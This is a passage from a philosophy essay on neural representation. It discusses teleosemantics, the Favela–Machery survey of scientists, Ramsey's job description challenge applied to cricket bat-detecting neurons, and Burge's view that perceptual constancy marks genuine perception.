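The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a way to soften the problem. In *Functions for Representation*, a chapter of a 2018 book, he allows functions to come from an organism's own past as well as from its ancestors'. A function in his sense is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning with feedback, or its past contribution to the organism's own survival.

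Reaching for an object illustrates both requirements. If experimenters move the target while a person's eyes are jumping to it, the arm corrects its path in mid-reach, even if the person never notices the change. When people put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees, they at first miss by nearly that much. With repeated attempts they hit the target again, and when they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction until they readjust. People with damage to the cerebellum can still correct a reach in progress but don't adapt to the goggles. So the nervous system has one mechanism that guides each reach and another that uses feedback to adjust the first.

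This matters for Swampman because he could learn too. When he first reaches for a cup, grasping it is not yet a function of anything in him, and the signals that guide his arm have no content. Shea accepts this consequence. But once feedback has preserved the movements that worked, Swampman reaches as he does partly because reaching that way succeeded before. The firing of his ganglion cells helps explain this success because it correlates with light from the cup, not because it correlates with pressure on his eyes. From then on, a flash caused by a thumb can count as an error, even though evolution played no part in giving the cells their function.

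It is still odd that the same firing in the same cells could represent nothing on Monday and misrepresent something on Friday. The alternatives are to say that Swampman's states never represent anything or that history doesn't matter at all, and which view is worst depends partly on which intuitions one is willing to give up. Other critics think Shea's conditions for representation are too easy to meet. On his definition, a plant that closes its flowers in response to both cold and changing light produces that outcome robustly, though only minimally so. The plant would still need to meet his other conditions before any of its states counted as representations.

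### When the function is in dispute

Teleosemantics explains why ganglion cells don't represent touch, which almost everyone already accepted, but it is less helpful where scientists disagree. Natural selection might have favoured the rope-detecting neuron because it helped animals avoid snakes, see branches, or both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein admit that there is no clear-cut way to find out what a biological system is for. They suggest studying how the system evolved and how changes in the environment affect behaviour, and they warn against inventing evolutionary stories to fit a favoured answer.

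Agreement on every fact about frogs and their ancestors might not settle what a frog's visual state represents. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and this fed its ancestors because such things were often nutritious. Millikan holds that the visual state represents food, because the system that controls the tongue needed food to do its job. Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that the frog's visual system was never sensitive to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. If a frog snaps at a small dark pellet, it has made an error according to Millikan but not according to Neander. Neander's view still leaves room for error, because frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

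It is similarly unclear whether a ganglion cell's strong response represents a difference in light or the edge of an object. Responding to differences in light presumably helped our ancestors because such differences often mark the edges of objects. At the border of a shadow, the response would be correct if it represented a difference in light, but wrong if it represented the edge of an object. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, are willing to say that in simple cases like the frog's, there is no fact about which of several closely related contents a state has. That seems reasonable for the ganglion cell too. Its response would still represent something about light, not pressure.

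### What 736 researchers said

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein believe that, in practice, ideas about function guide neuroscientists when they decide what a cell represents. A survey reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* partly tests this. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 recruitment emails, and 736 people completed the questionnaire. They excluded some of these people from the analysis, including those who failed a check question and the small group of cognitive scientists.

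Each participant read four short descriptions of brain recordings, in random order. After each, they rated six statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The statements described the brain activity as representing the stimulus, being about it, identifying it, responding to it, processing it, or carrying information about it. Three of the four descriptions came in two versions, which the researchers assigned at random.

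In one pair of versions, half the participants read about a single neuron and half about a whole brain area, and this made almost no difference to their ratings. In another pair, the area responded either to faces alone or to both faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say that the area represented faces when it responded only to them, though the effect was modest (about 0.3 standard deviations). Among neuroscientists, the effect was about 0.1 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

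The third pair is most relevant to function. Some participants read only that the area's activity correlated with faces, while others also learned how the area fitted into a larger network. The extra information had no detectable effect on whether they said that the area represented faces. In all three studies, the choice of words affected answers far more than the facts about the brain did. Which of the six statements people were rating accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their answers, while the most that any difference between versions accounted for was about 3 percent.

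The survey tested a different idea of function from Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's, so its result is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. Favela and Machery asked about what a part currently contributes to a larger system, an idea they take from the philosopher Robert Cummins. They did not tell participants what natural selection or learning had favoured. Many participants would also have known that the area in the story, the fusiform face area, helps to recognise faces, so even those who read only about a correlation may have assumed that it had a function.

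The fourth study concerned the face area's single response to a house, which resembles the rope-detecting neuron's response to a hose. Neuroscientists and psychologists were more reluctant than philosophers to call the face area's response a misrepresentation. Favela and Machery infer from this reluctance that the scientists may not be distinguishing representations from natural signs such as tree rings. A commenter on their later summary suggested a simpler explanation, that scientists want to know much more about what a brain area is doing before they call its response a mistake. Favela and Machery concede in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* that their data can't rule this out.

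### Reform, eliminate or tolerate

Scientists are unsure how to apply the word "representation", and Favela and Machery have softened their view of what to do about it. In *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), an early version of the paper, they argued that scientists should either reform the concept or stop using it. In the published paper, they stay neutral between these options but still hold that the concept needs to be more precise. In the later summary, they doubt that either option would work, because neuroscientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and the word is too widespread to remove. They add a third option, living with an imprecise concept, as biologists have done with "gene".

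Much of neuroscience could drop the word "representation" more easily than it might seem, since the survey's participants were comfortable with "responds to" and "carries information about". But ganglion cells respond to both light and pressure, and their firing can carry information about either. To say what is special about light, scientists would need to bring back at least the idea of function.

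In a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, also from 2023, Richmond argues that the survey doesn't justify reforming or eliminating the concept. The survey shows that scientists can't confidently sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but this is a problem only if the concept's usefulness depends on such sorting. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, though they would probably be puzzled by a questionnaire asking whether traffic is a fluid. Richmond would rather test what scientists can do with the concept, such as which predictions they make when they think of a brain area as representing something.

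In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond proposes that talk of representation lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the heavens, contains a pin that slides in a slot. Researchers understand this part by treating it as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion and using what they know about the moon to model how the part moves. The formula for the ganglion cell can be read the same way, since it describes a circuit of cells and chemical signals as if it were subtracting one amount of light from another.

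This account plausibly explains why it is useful to say that retinal cells represent things, but it doesn't show whether they do. Fluid equations can describe traffic well even though traffic isn't a fluid. Likewise, a retinal cell might represent nothing even if treating it as a representation is the best way to understand it. Richmond is content to leave that question aside, but anyone who wants to know whether the cell can misrepresent the light has to address it.

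Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the concept's imprecision. Scientists use the concept to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide, but they don't yet know whether a successful explanation will refer to single neurons or to patterns across whole networks, or which features of the environment will matter. A strict definition now could lead researchers to abandon promising work. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still reject uses of the word that serve only to make a result sound more important.

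Their argument works well for the rope-detecting neuron, because further research could reveal what the neuron contributes to an animal's life. It works less well for ganglion cells, which we understand far better. More recordings are unlikely to settle whether a cell that has the function of responding to light thereby represents light. Ramsey thinks that a mere detector doesn't represent anything, and Burge says the same of the retina, although both can accept that these things have functions.

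## Bat detectors in crickets: the case for and against counting simple detectors

The claim that a mere detector represents nothing is easier to assess in an animal where one neuron links a stimulus to an action. Field crickets flying at night steer away from the ultrasonic calls of hunting bats, and physiologists have traced most of the path from the call to the turn.

### From a bat's call to a turn

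In their review *Bursting neurons and ultrasound avoidance in crickets*, Marsat and Pollack (2012) report that male crickets sing at 3 to 6 kHz. Other crickets are attracted to sounds in this range and avoid much higher ones, with a sharp boundary at around 16 kHz. Hearing ultrasound gives a cricket early warning of bats. It should be able to hear a bat 10 to 18 metres away, while many bats detect insects only at about 5 to 10 metres because an insect's body returns a faint echo.

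The cricket's ears are on its front legs. Each ear has 60 to 70 receptor cells, and about a quarter of them respond mainly to high frequencies. These cells excite a neuron called Ascending Neuron 2, or AN2, which carries the signal from the thorax to the brain. There is one AN2 on each side of the body, and the difference between the two sides reflects where the sound is coming from. The cricket then turns away from the sound by changing its wingbeat and swinging its abdomen, hind legs and antennae. All this takes 30 to 40 milliseconds.

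In the 1980s, Nolen and Hoy recorded from AN2 in tethered crickets that were beating their wings as if in flight. When they silenced AN2 electrically, the steering muscles stopped responding to ultrasound. When they made AN2 fire, the muscles responded without any sound. The neuron has to fire at 180 spikes a second or more. Marsat and Pollack later found that only bursts, tight clusters of spikes, cause steering, while isolated spikes have no detectable effect. The cricket also has to be moving. AN2 responds to ultrasound just as strongly in a resting cricket as in a flying one, but a resting cricket does nothing and a walking one reacts only weakly.

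An experimenter can use the firing rate within a burst to estimate how long a peak in the sound lasted, but changing this rate does not change the cricket's escape turn. Adding spikes to the burst does make the turn larger.

Some bacteria that do best in water with little oxygen have a much simpler detector. They contain small magnetic structures called magnetosomes, which line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field like a compass needle, without any nerves. Away from the equator the field slopes, so a bacterium that swims along it in the right direction reaches deeper water, where there is less oxygen. A bar magnet in the wrong place can send it up into water with too much oxygen.

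### The job description challenge

To count a burst in AN2 as a representation of a bat, we have to say what the burst does that makes it one. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, calls this the job description challenge. The content we assign to a state must help explain what the state does in the system, so merely assigning one isn't enough. A hiker's map meets the challenge easily, because its match to the trails helps explain why someone who follows it gets home.

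Ramsey thinks simple detectors are not representations. The firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger and causes the shot, but nobody supposes that it represents the trigger's position. The immune system responds reliably to infections without having the job of representing them. According to Ramsey, a structure that responds to one thing and causes another is only a relay circuit or causal mediator. AN2 seems to fit this description well. Ultrasound excites the receptors, the receptors excite AN2, and AN2 makes the cricket turn.

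Ramsey's doubts began in the 1980s, when he was a graduate student in San Diego. He asked how the internal nodes of artificial networks were supposed to function as representations, and people often shrugged and asked what else they could be doing. He does accept some representations, including internal models that a system uses to work out facts about the world. But if he is right about detectors, many theories in neuroscience that mention representations don't need them and are closer to behaviourism than their supporters think.

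Physiologists also call AN2 a relay, but they don't necessarily agree with Ramsey. Christian, Nowotny and Schöneich (2026), in *Flupyradifurone impairs the processing of sound signals by the ascending interneurons*, describe both AN2 and its low-frequency counterpart, AN1, as relay neurons. They also write that crickets need an accurate representation of the calling song in AN1's firing to find mates.

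### Dretske's structuring causes

Dretske tried to give content an explanatory role by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Pressing a doorbell is the triggering cause of the ring, because it explains why the bell rings now. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

On Dretske's account, content explains behaviour as a structuring cause. Suppose learning or natural selection connects an internal state to a movement because the state usually occurs under a condition in which the movement would benefit the animal. Then the fact that the state indicates that condition helps explain why it causes the movement. In the cricket, the state is a burst in AN2, the condition is a nearby bat and the movement is a turn. Ultrasound triggers each burst, but bursts cause turns because such bursts occurred when bats were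 near the cricket's ancestors.

Dretske himself didn't draw this conclusion about crickets. He was willing to call unlearned detectors representations, but he thought content explains behaviour only when the animal has learned the connection. Artiga rejects both of his reasons for requiring learning.

One of Dretske's reasons was that natural selection explains why a trait is common but not why an individual has it. Borrowing a comparison from Cummins, he noted that Clyde's preference for redheads does not explain why Doris, his current favourite, has red hair. Artiga replies that most philosophers now think selection can help explain why traits such as eyes arise, because it changes which new variants a population is likely to produce. He adds that Dretske's theory needs selection only to maintain the connection between R and E. He concedes that philosophers still disagree about whether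 selection explains why a particular individual has a trait, so his reply works better as an explanation of why crickets in general turn away from bats than of why a particular cricket does.

Dretske's other reason was that an unlearned response is not sensitive to what the state indicates. If a recent freak of nature made the state that signals a bat to a moth signal a willing mate instead, the moth would still flee. But Dretske had to specify that the change was too recent for selection to have acted. As Artiga points out, an animal that had learned to flee would also keep fleeing if the change was too recent for it to have learned anything new.

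Something like the change Dretske imagined seems to have happened over many generations. In *Evolution of a Communication System by Sensory Exploitation of Startle Behavior*, Hofstede, Schöneich and colleagues (2015) studied crickets whose males call at unusually high frequencies. The females answer with vibrations, a response that appears to have evolved from the startle reaction to bats. Another cricket species has spread to islands in French Polynesia that have no bats, so ultrasound no longer signals danger there. Marsat and Pollack report that louder ultrasound is needed to excite AN2 or cause steering in the island crickets than in members of the species that live among bats. The island crickets may differ only because the few that founded their populations happened to be different, but both cases fit the idea that what a sound signalled in the past shapes what a detector does now.

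Ramsey can accept all this history. A gunsmith connects the firing pin to the trigger because the pin will then move when the trigger does, but this doesn't give the pin the function of indicating what the trigger is doing. Similarly, selection may have recruited AN2 because its activity correlates with the presence of bats, but only to work as a relay.

### Artiga's case for detectors

Many philosophers who count detectors as representations do so reluctantly. Millikan, for example, thinks they are representations "in the way zero is a number". Artiga defends the stronger claim that many detectors are full-blown representations, which he calls Strong Liberal Representationalism. He argues that they do what we expect of representations in general, because their content helps explain behaviour and guides research, and because they can be wrong.

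To support the claim about behaviour, Artiga tries to show that detectors qualify on several accounts of how content explains, including Ramsey's. Ramsey accepts that the symbols in an adding machine represent numbers, because otherwise we couldn't understand what the machine does as addition. Artiga argues that we likewise can't understand how a cricket avoids predators unless activity in its receptors stands for ultrasound and bursts in AN2 stand for bats.

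The comparison with an adding machine is weaker than it looks, because a machine is adding only if its symbols stand for numbers, whereas a cricket that turns away from a bat has avoided a predator whether or not anything inside it stands for one. Artiga considers a related objection, that a state of this kind represents only if the system's final output does too, and replies that nothing in Ramsey's reasoning justifies this restriction. He may be right, but it still isn't clear that avoiding a bat requires representations in the way that adding does.

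Shea's account suits the cricket better, because it uses content to explain successful behaviour. Suppose a robot keeps stopping at a charging point. One component tracks how far it has come, and another tracks how far it still has to go and controls its speed. We have to mention these distances to explain why the robot stops in the right place, just as we have to mention that AN2 tracks bats to explain why the cricket escapes. Shea doubts that most detectors qualify as representations, since their effects often aren't robust in his sense. Artiga answers that robustness would make the cricket succeed more often, but that content can help explain its successes even without robustness.

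The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that the causal chain from the bat's call to the cricket's turn already explains the escape. Artiga replies with the case of male clothes moths, which pest controllers lure into traps with pheromones. The trap contains no female, so a female can't be causing the moths to approach. On his view, they approach because an internal state represents a female. The fact that pheromones usually occur with females isn't enough to explain why females matter, since pheromones also occur with night-time and, in some places, with traps. To explain that, we have to say that the moth's mechanism has the function of steering it towards females.

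A critic can explain the behavior by the detector's function without saying that the detector represents anything. Artiga replies that the functional and representational explanations aren't rivals. If teleosemantics is true, having a certain function and carrying certain information is representing, so anyone who cites the function has already cited the content. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts teleosemantics, but Artiga set out to rely on that theory as little as possible. The moth trap is good evidence that a detector's function matters to the explanation, but weaker evidence that the function is to represent, which is what Ramsey denies.

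The argument from research has a similar problem. Artiga says that treating AN2's activity as a representation led scientists to ask which firing pattern was its vehicle, and they found it was the burst. Yet someone who regarded AN2 as a relay could also have asked which of its spikes cause steering. A better example is how ants deal with their dead. Different species recognise corpses by different chemicals, and they may scatter the corpses, bury them, eat them or put them in special chambers. According to Artiga, these mechanisms all represent dead nestmates. We can't see what they have in common from the chemicals or movements alone, but we might see it from their function, and Artiga acknowledges that they also all produce behaviour that deals with corpses.

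Detectors do better when it comes to error. Living ants carry the chemicals that mark a corpse, but they also produce other chemicals that stop their nestmates from reacting. If a living ant fails to produce these, its nestmates carry it out of the nest. On Artiga's view, they have falsely represented it as a corpse. Some philosophers require more, such as the ability to use the state when its object is absent, as in planning, or to notice one's own mistakes. Artiga replies that a state can be wrong without either ability. Noticing a mistake seems to require representing one's own representations, and it would be odd to demand this of every state that can be mistaken.

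A detector can malfunction without making an error in this sense. Christian and colleagues injected crickets with an insecticide, flupyradifurone, and recorded from AN1 and AN2. At moderately high doses, both neurons fired much more in silence and responded less to sound. At one dose, their combined firing without sound reached a median of 143 spikes a second, compared with 27 before treatment. This is below the 180 that Nolen and Hoy found AN2 alone needed, although they studied a different species. At their most active, the poisoned neurons fired at very regular intervals, not in bursts. If bursts are the vehicle of the representation, this firing may not falsely represent a bat and may only be noise that makes real warnings harder to detect. The bursts that Nolen and Hoy produced in silence are a clearer case of error.

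### Flies, food and small dark things

Errors are harder to identify among naturally occurring false alarms. Millikan and Neander's dispute showed that a frog snapping at a BB pellet makes an error if its visual state represents food, but not if the state represents just something small, dark and moving.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two sources of this uncertainty. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that stay silent until a small target moves across its view in a particular direction. When they fire, the dragonfly darts after the target, and it catches its prey about 95 percent of the time. One source is the chain of causes, since the neurons might represent a mosquito or the pattern of light it casts on the eye. The other is that the mosquito has many properties, such as being an insect, small, nutritious, and not poisonous.

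Millikan's theory can identify which cause in the chain the dragonfly's neurons represent. The dragonfly's muscles could do their job of catching food only if a mosquito was in a certain place, so the neurons represent the mosquito and not the light. But Artiga argues that the theory doesn't determine which of the mosquito's properties the neurons represent, because several of those properties helped dragonflies survive. Saying that the neurons represent all of these properties at once doesn't solve the problem, because no scientist would describe their content that way.

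A real cricket raises the same difficulty. *Neurophysiology goes wild* describes a rainforest cricket with a neuron that probably corresponds to AN2. This neuron fires in bursts of up to 700 spikes a second in response to bat calls, but it responds much the same way to the short, high-pitched calls of some katydids, which are relatives of crickets. The responses to katydids are false alarms if the bursts represent bats, but correct if the bursts represent sudden, intense ultrasound.

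Artiga thinks his case for detectors can leave such questions open, because the content would help explain the behaviour whichever description we chose. He also notes that errors are possible on any of these readings, since an electrode can make a neuron fire when there is neither a bat nor any ultrasound. But the readings don't explain the same things. If a burst represents a bat, that explains why responding to a katydid is a mistake, whereas if it represents ultrasound, there was no mistake to explain. So a liberal can be confident that the rainforest cricket's neuron can make errors without knowing how often it does so on an ordinary night.

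### Stricter requirements

Some philosophers who like teleosemantics but think it ascribes representation too widely have added conditions. Schulte requires the producer of a representation to be capable of perceptual constancy. This excludes the magnetic bacterium and probably AN2. The neuron adjusts to background noise, so that only peaks well above the recent level cause bursts, but this filters sounds without computing the bat's distance. The drawback of Schulte's condition is that the output of a simple sensor can never represent anything by itself, however cleverly an animal uses it.

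Patrick Butlin takes that problem seriously and looks instead at the consumer, the system that uses the sensor's output. He argues that a simple sensor's output can represent if its consumer is capable of independent action. The bacterium fails again, because nothing in it decides what to do about the field. AN2 is a less clear case. Its bursts steer a flying cricket but not a resting one, so the cricket's brain must combine them with information about what the cricket is doing. That alone doesn't show independent action, though, since some car horns work only when the ignition is on. *An auditory-responsive interneuron descending from the cricket brain* notes that researchers have not identified the brain neurons that control avoidance steering, so it is hard to say more about the brain's role.

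*Representation Re-construed* offers a more permissive answer. It proposes that scientists ascribe representations only to things they see as organisms, meaning things with goals, behaviour that serves those goals and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. A state of such a mechanism represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it, described in a way that matters to the organism's goals. This excludes the firing pin, because we don't see guns as having goals or behaviour of their own. It also excludes the heart, whose activity isn't part of a mechanism for behaviour. It includes AN2. It also favours saying that the frog's state represents an insect, since frogs benefit from eating insects but not BB pellets.

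This proposal's weakness is that people differ in what they are willing to see as an organism. *Representation Re-construed* treats Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans around an MIT laboratory, as a borderline case. *Firing feature-driven neural circuits with scalable memristive neurons for robotic obstacle avoidance* describes a circuit for avoiding obstacles that engineers have since based on the cricket's AN2. Two people could agree about every part of a robot with this circuit but disagree about whether the circuit represents obstacles, only because one finds the robot more lifelike. The proposal can allow for this because it is meant to explain when scientists ascribe representations, not what makes something a representation. For the same reason, it doesn't answer Ramsey's original challenge.

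Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, does try to answer the challenge, but for directive states, which shape what a system does instead of describing the world. An intention to buy milk is an example. Ward calls a state that merely sets off a fixed behaviour a "trigger" and regards triggers as the counterpart of Ramsey's detectors. To represent, a directive state must make a specific contribution to some outcome and be able to do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Activity that keeps someone balanced while they throw a ball therefore doesn't represent throwing, even though they couldn't throw without it.

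The second condition reflects Ward's view that such representations explain how a system reaches the same result in changing circumstances. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead it to grasp objects of many shapes, with different fingers and from different starting positions. Saying that the state represents grasping is useful because it identifies what these movements have in common. A motor neuron in the spinal cord, by contrast, can make its muscle contract only by firing and releasing a chemical onto it. Ward excludes the motor neuron and the heart, and the bacterium's magnetosomes would presumably fail too, since they only turn the cell.

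This condition is only as clear as the distinction between one behaviour and another. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these were different behaviours, the heart might meet the condition. Ward suggests letting the purpose of the explanation decide, but then the same state could count as a representation in one scientist's explanation and not in another's. The alternative is to count behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently, which Ward admits may be circular. The condition also conflicts with how neuroscientists talk, since they often describe activity as a motor command without checking whether it can lead to more than one behaviour. Ward accepts this conflict and thinks scientists should ascribe directive content less often.

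On this account, AN2 looks like a trigger. More spikes in a burst produce a larger turn of the same kind. AN2 may have other effects, since it probably also responds to courtship song and passes the signal to the brain. But Ward requires different behaviours that lead to the same outcome, and courting isn't another way of escaping from a bat. So a burst probably doesn't represent an instruction to escape. It might still represent a bat, because Ward takes no position on whether detectors can describe the world.

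## Size constancy: Burge's line between sensory registration and perception

A burst in the cricket's AN2 neuron depends on the sound that reaches the ear, and the neuron does not compute the bat's distance. Human vision does take distance into account. A person 1.8 metres tall spans about 20.4 degrees of the visual field at 5 metres and about 10.3 degrees at 10 metres. Their image on the retina shrinks by about half as they walk from one distance to the other, but they still look roughly the same height. Psychologists call this size constancy, and Burge thinks capacities of this kind separate genuine representation from mere sensing.

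### Why the retinal image is not enough

The angle that a person fills depends on both height and distance. For someone standing upright in the middle of the view, the relation is:

h = 2d tan(θ/2)

Here h is the person's height, d is their distance and θ is the angle. A distance of 5 metres and an angle of 20.4 degrees give a height of 1.8 metres, and so do 10 metres and 10.3 degrees. But a toddler 0.9 metres tall also fills 10.3 degrees at 5 metres, as does a 3.6-metre statue at 20 metres, so the angle alone doesn't determine the height. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem, and it also affects shape, colour and distance.

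To recover the height, the visual system has to combine the angle with a cue to distance. One cue is convergence, the inward turn of the eyes when they fixate a nearby point. If the eyes are 6.3 centimetres apart, their lines of sight meet at about 7.2 degrees for an object half a metre away, but only 0.7 degrees at 5 metres. *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* (Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, 2014) states that convergence is useful only up to about six metres. Beyond that, vision has to rely on other cues, such as texture, motion and the surrounding scene.

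Many of these cues are reliable only in ordinary surroundings. An Ames room has a back wall that slants away from the viewer, but through a peephole it looks like a normal rectangular room. Suppose someone 1.8 metres tall stands in a corner of a very large Ames room, 10 metres from the peephole, and the corner looks only 5 metres away. They fill 10.3 degrees of the viewer's visual field, as someone 0.9 metres tall would at 5 metres, so they look very small.

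### Registration, perception and accuracy

It is hard to explain this illusion without saying that the viewer's visual state is inaccurate about the person's height. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that a state represents, in his sense, only if the best scientific explanation of it has to mention the conditions under which it would be accurate.

Burge classes states that fail the test as sensory registration. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he says that features of the environment cause these states, and that the states correlate with those features and have the function of doing so, but that accuracy conditions are not part of their nature. Perceptual states do have accuracy conditions, and they depend on perceptual constancies, which Burge defines as capacities "to represent a given particular or attribute as the same" even when sensory stimulation varies greatly. He is certain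 that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

Scientists often use "representation" more broadly, for any state that carries useful information. Burge calls this use deflationary. He doesn't think it is always a mistake, but he thinks information and biological function fully explain such cases, so talk of accuracy is redundant.

Teleosemanticists would answer that function is what makes a state accurate or inaccurate. Burge replies that there is a "root mismatch" between accuracy and function. He imagines an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. If the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile, the false alarms may improve its chances of survival, so misrepresenting can be biologically useful. This is true, but Millikan can accept it. On her theory, a beaver's splash is false if there is no danger, even if diving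 happens to benefit the beavers that day. Burge's example counts against equating accuracy with usefulness on each occasion, but teleosemanticists need not equate them. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, argues that one can accept some of Burge's insights about perception within a theory of content that appeals to function, and doubts that Burge's own rejection of such theories is coherent.

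Burge's test counts the retina's activity as registration. He says that the first inputs to a perceptual system and the very early results of processing them do not represent, so a ganglion cell only registers a pattern of light. He is less definite about V1, the first area of the cortex to process most visual signals, and allows that some states there may attribute features to small parts of a shape or may merely register them. The boundary depends on where constancies begin, and brain anatomy alone doesn't settle that.

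Burge's criterion does not mention consciousness. He describes the steps from retinal stimulation to perception as unconscious and automatic. The visual system operates according to certain principles without representing them, just as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them. Searle said something similar about the Ponzo illusion, in which he saw a mechanism but no unconscious inference. They disagree about when the mechanism's product represents something. Searle requires the product to be accessible to consciousness, whereas Burge requires a constancy, though he also holds that a perception belongs to the whole individual, a claim that blindsight will test.

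### Can we define constancy without assuming representation?

Burge uses the word "represent" to define constancy. If we have to know whether a toad represents size before we can say it has size constancy, we can't use its size constancy as evidence that it represents size.

Green points out in *Structure Constancy* that the definition is also ambiguous. Representing a person's height "as the same" might mean representing that the height is unchanged, which involves a comparison, or it might only mean attributing the same height on two occasions. The second, weaker reading suits Burge better because he wants to include animals with simple minds, but on either reading the animal already represents height.

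Adams and Maher avoid this problem in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* by defining a constancy mechanism as one that produces a single type of response to varying stimulation, where that response tracks a single type of thing in the environment. An experimenter can check for this by moving objects around and recording the responses. But Burge then needs an argument that such tracking amounts to representation, and Adams and Maher don't think he has one.

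Adams and Maher compare size constancy with shivering. In their view, shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped too low, and it can go wrong by starting when the temperature is normal. Burge would count this as a mere sensory response. Adams and Maher argue that the main difference is that shivering indicates something inside the body while a visual state indicates something further away, and they see no reason why distance should matter. Burge says constancies separate how things are from how they happen to affect the perceiver. They reply that a retinal image is just as real as the person who casts it, so separating the two doesn't separate appearance from reality.

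Burge could say that distance matters because it creates the underdetermination problem. A retinal image half the size might come from a smaller person or from one who is further away, and the visual system has to distinguish between these. When it gets this wrong, we can say exactly what the error is. Error is therefore more informative here than it is for shivering, but someone who accepts that shivering can misfire may wonder why only the more informative kind should count as real error.

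Adams and Maher also set a stricter requirement, that a system's errors count as inaccuracies only if the system can change its behaviour in response to them. A constancy mechanism can't do this on its own. They suggest that vervet monkeys might qualify, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls. But much less social correction may meet the requirement as they state it. People adapt their reaching when they wear goggles that shift the scene, which suggests that the nervous system as a whole can respond to some of its own errors, even if the mechanism for size constancy can't.

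### Flies, converging eyes and gin

Even if constancy does mark perception, it has to pick out the right mechanisms, and Ganson and colleagues argue that it doesn't. One of their examples is the fruit fly. When the scene in front of a fly moves, the fly turns the same way. But when the fly itself turns left, the scene slides to the right across its eyes, and if it responded to that movement too, it would undo its own turn. The fly must therefore distinguish movement in the world from movement it causes itself, and it can plausibly do so using its own motor commands.

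This looks like a constancy, because the fly responds to what is moving outside it across very different patterns of stimulation. But the fly only needs to combine the visual motion with the motor command, so it doesn't have to fill any gap in its data with an assumption about the world. Burge describes a similar case as "computation without representation" and seems to deny that such cases are genuine constancies. Ganson and colleagues find this ad hoc, since psychologists treat seeing which way something lies as ordinary perception.

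Convergence also poses a problem for Burge's distinction. He calls seeing distance by convergence one of the simplest constancies, because a red circle, a blue square and a moving black body can all look equally far away. But if the eyes are fixating an object, the directions in which they point are enough to calculate its distance, so again the available information leaves no gap to fill.

The difficulty extends to size. If convergence gives the distance of a cup on the table, the formula gives its height without any guess about the surroundings. A strict requirement that perception go beyond its data would then suggest that seeing the height of a nearby cup is computation without representation, while seeing the height of someone 10 metres away is perception, and nobody wants to draw the line there.

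Burge answers that convergence doesn't determine that anything is present where the lines of sight meet, because the stimulation might be abnormal and the viewer might be suffering an illusion. Ganson and colleagues reply that convergence serves to find the distance to that point, whether or not it contains an object. Burge's answer also seems too broad. Abnormal stimulation can set off any sensor, including the nerves that trigger shivering, so the underdetermination it creates can't be what separates perception from registration.

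Burge could relax the criterion and count any stable response to changing stimulation, but Ganson and colleagues argue that far too much would then qualify. A drinker can still detect the juniper in a gin after it is slightly diluted, and a burning pain can keep its burning quality as it gets slightly stronger. Burge replies that "not all selectivity with respect to proximal stimulation marks a perceptual constancy", where proximal stimulation is what happens at the sense organs. That seems right, and size constancy suggests why: one pattern of stimulation could have two different causes, and the response has to distinguish them. But convergence does not fit this description well, so Burge may have to give up either his explanation of why constancies matter or one of his favourite examples.

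### Smell, temperature and pain

Constancies also occur outside vision. Cohen's *Perceptual constancy* mentions that something can sound equally loud from a metre away and from across a room, although much less energy reaches the ear from the greater distance. Smell is harder to classify. Burge doubts that it is perceptual, because the mixtures of chemicals in air or water are shifting and formless.

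Burge's main example is the salmon, which crosses thousands of miles of ocean and finds its home stream partly by smell. He grants that its sense of smell mimics direction constancy, but he thinks it lacks a state that determines both the direction and the distance of the source without the fish having to sample the water in one place after another. Endre Begby, who reviewed Burge's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2010, objects that this only shows that salmon lack the constancies we know from vision. A salmon learns the odour of its stream before or during its journey to the sea, remembers it throughout its time in the ocean, and picks it out again from constantly changing mixtures. That looks like a constancy of odour. Localising a source may be a good sign of perception in animals with eyes, but Burge's own definition of constancy doesn't require it. If Begby is right, Burge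 can keep his criterion but has misapplied it to smell.

The sense of temperature gives Burge more support. In an influential 1996 paper, Kathleen Akins argued that this sense indicates how the body is being affected and is not a faithful measure of temperature. She calls such senses "narcissistic". Burge cites her work as a major stimulus for his own, because it suggests that a sense can guide behaviour well without describing the world.

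Pain may be a similar case. Adams and Maher imagine a man looking for a scorpion who catches a plastic one in his net and then sits on a real one. His visual experience of the plastic scorpion was inaccurate, but they think it makes no sense to call the pain from the real one accurate or inaccurate. On this view, pain is conscious without representing anything, so consciousness would not be sufficient for representation, just as it is not necessary for it.

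Someone who thinks that pain represents damage to the body will see the exclusion of pain as a reason to doubt Burge's criterion. People who have lost a foot sometimes feel pain in the missing foot, which looks like a mistake about where something is happening. Burge's criterion counts this as a mistake only if some constancy helps to locate pains, but it is not obvious that our willingness to call it a mistake depends on finding such a constancy.

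### Does perceptual psychology need accuracy?

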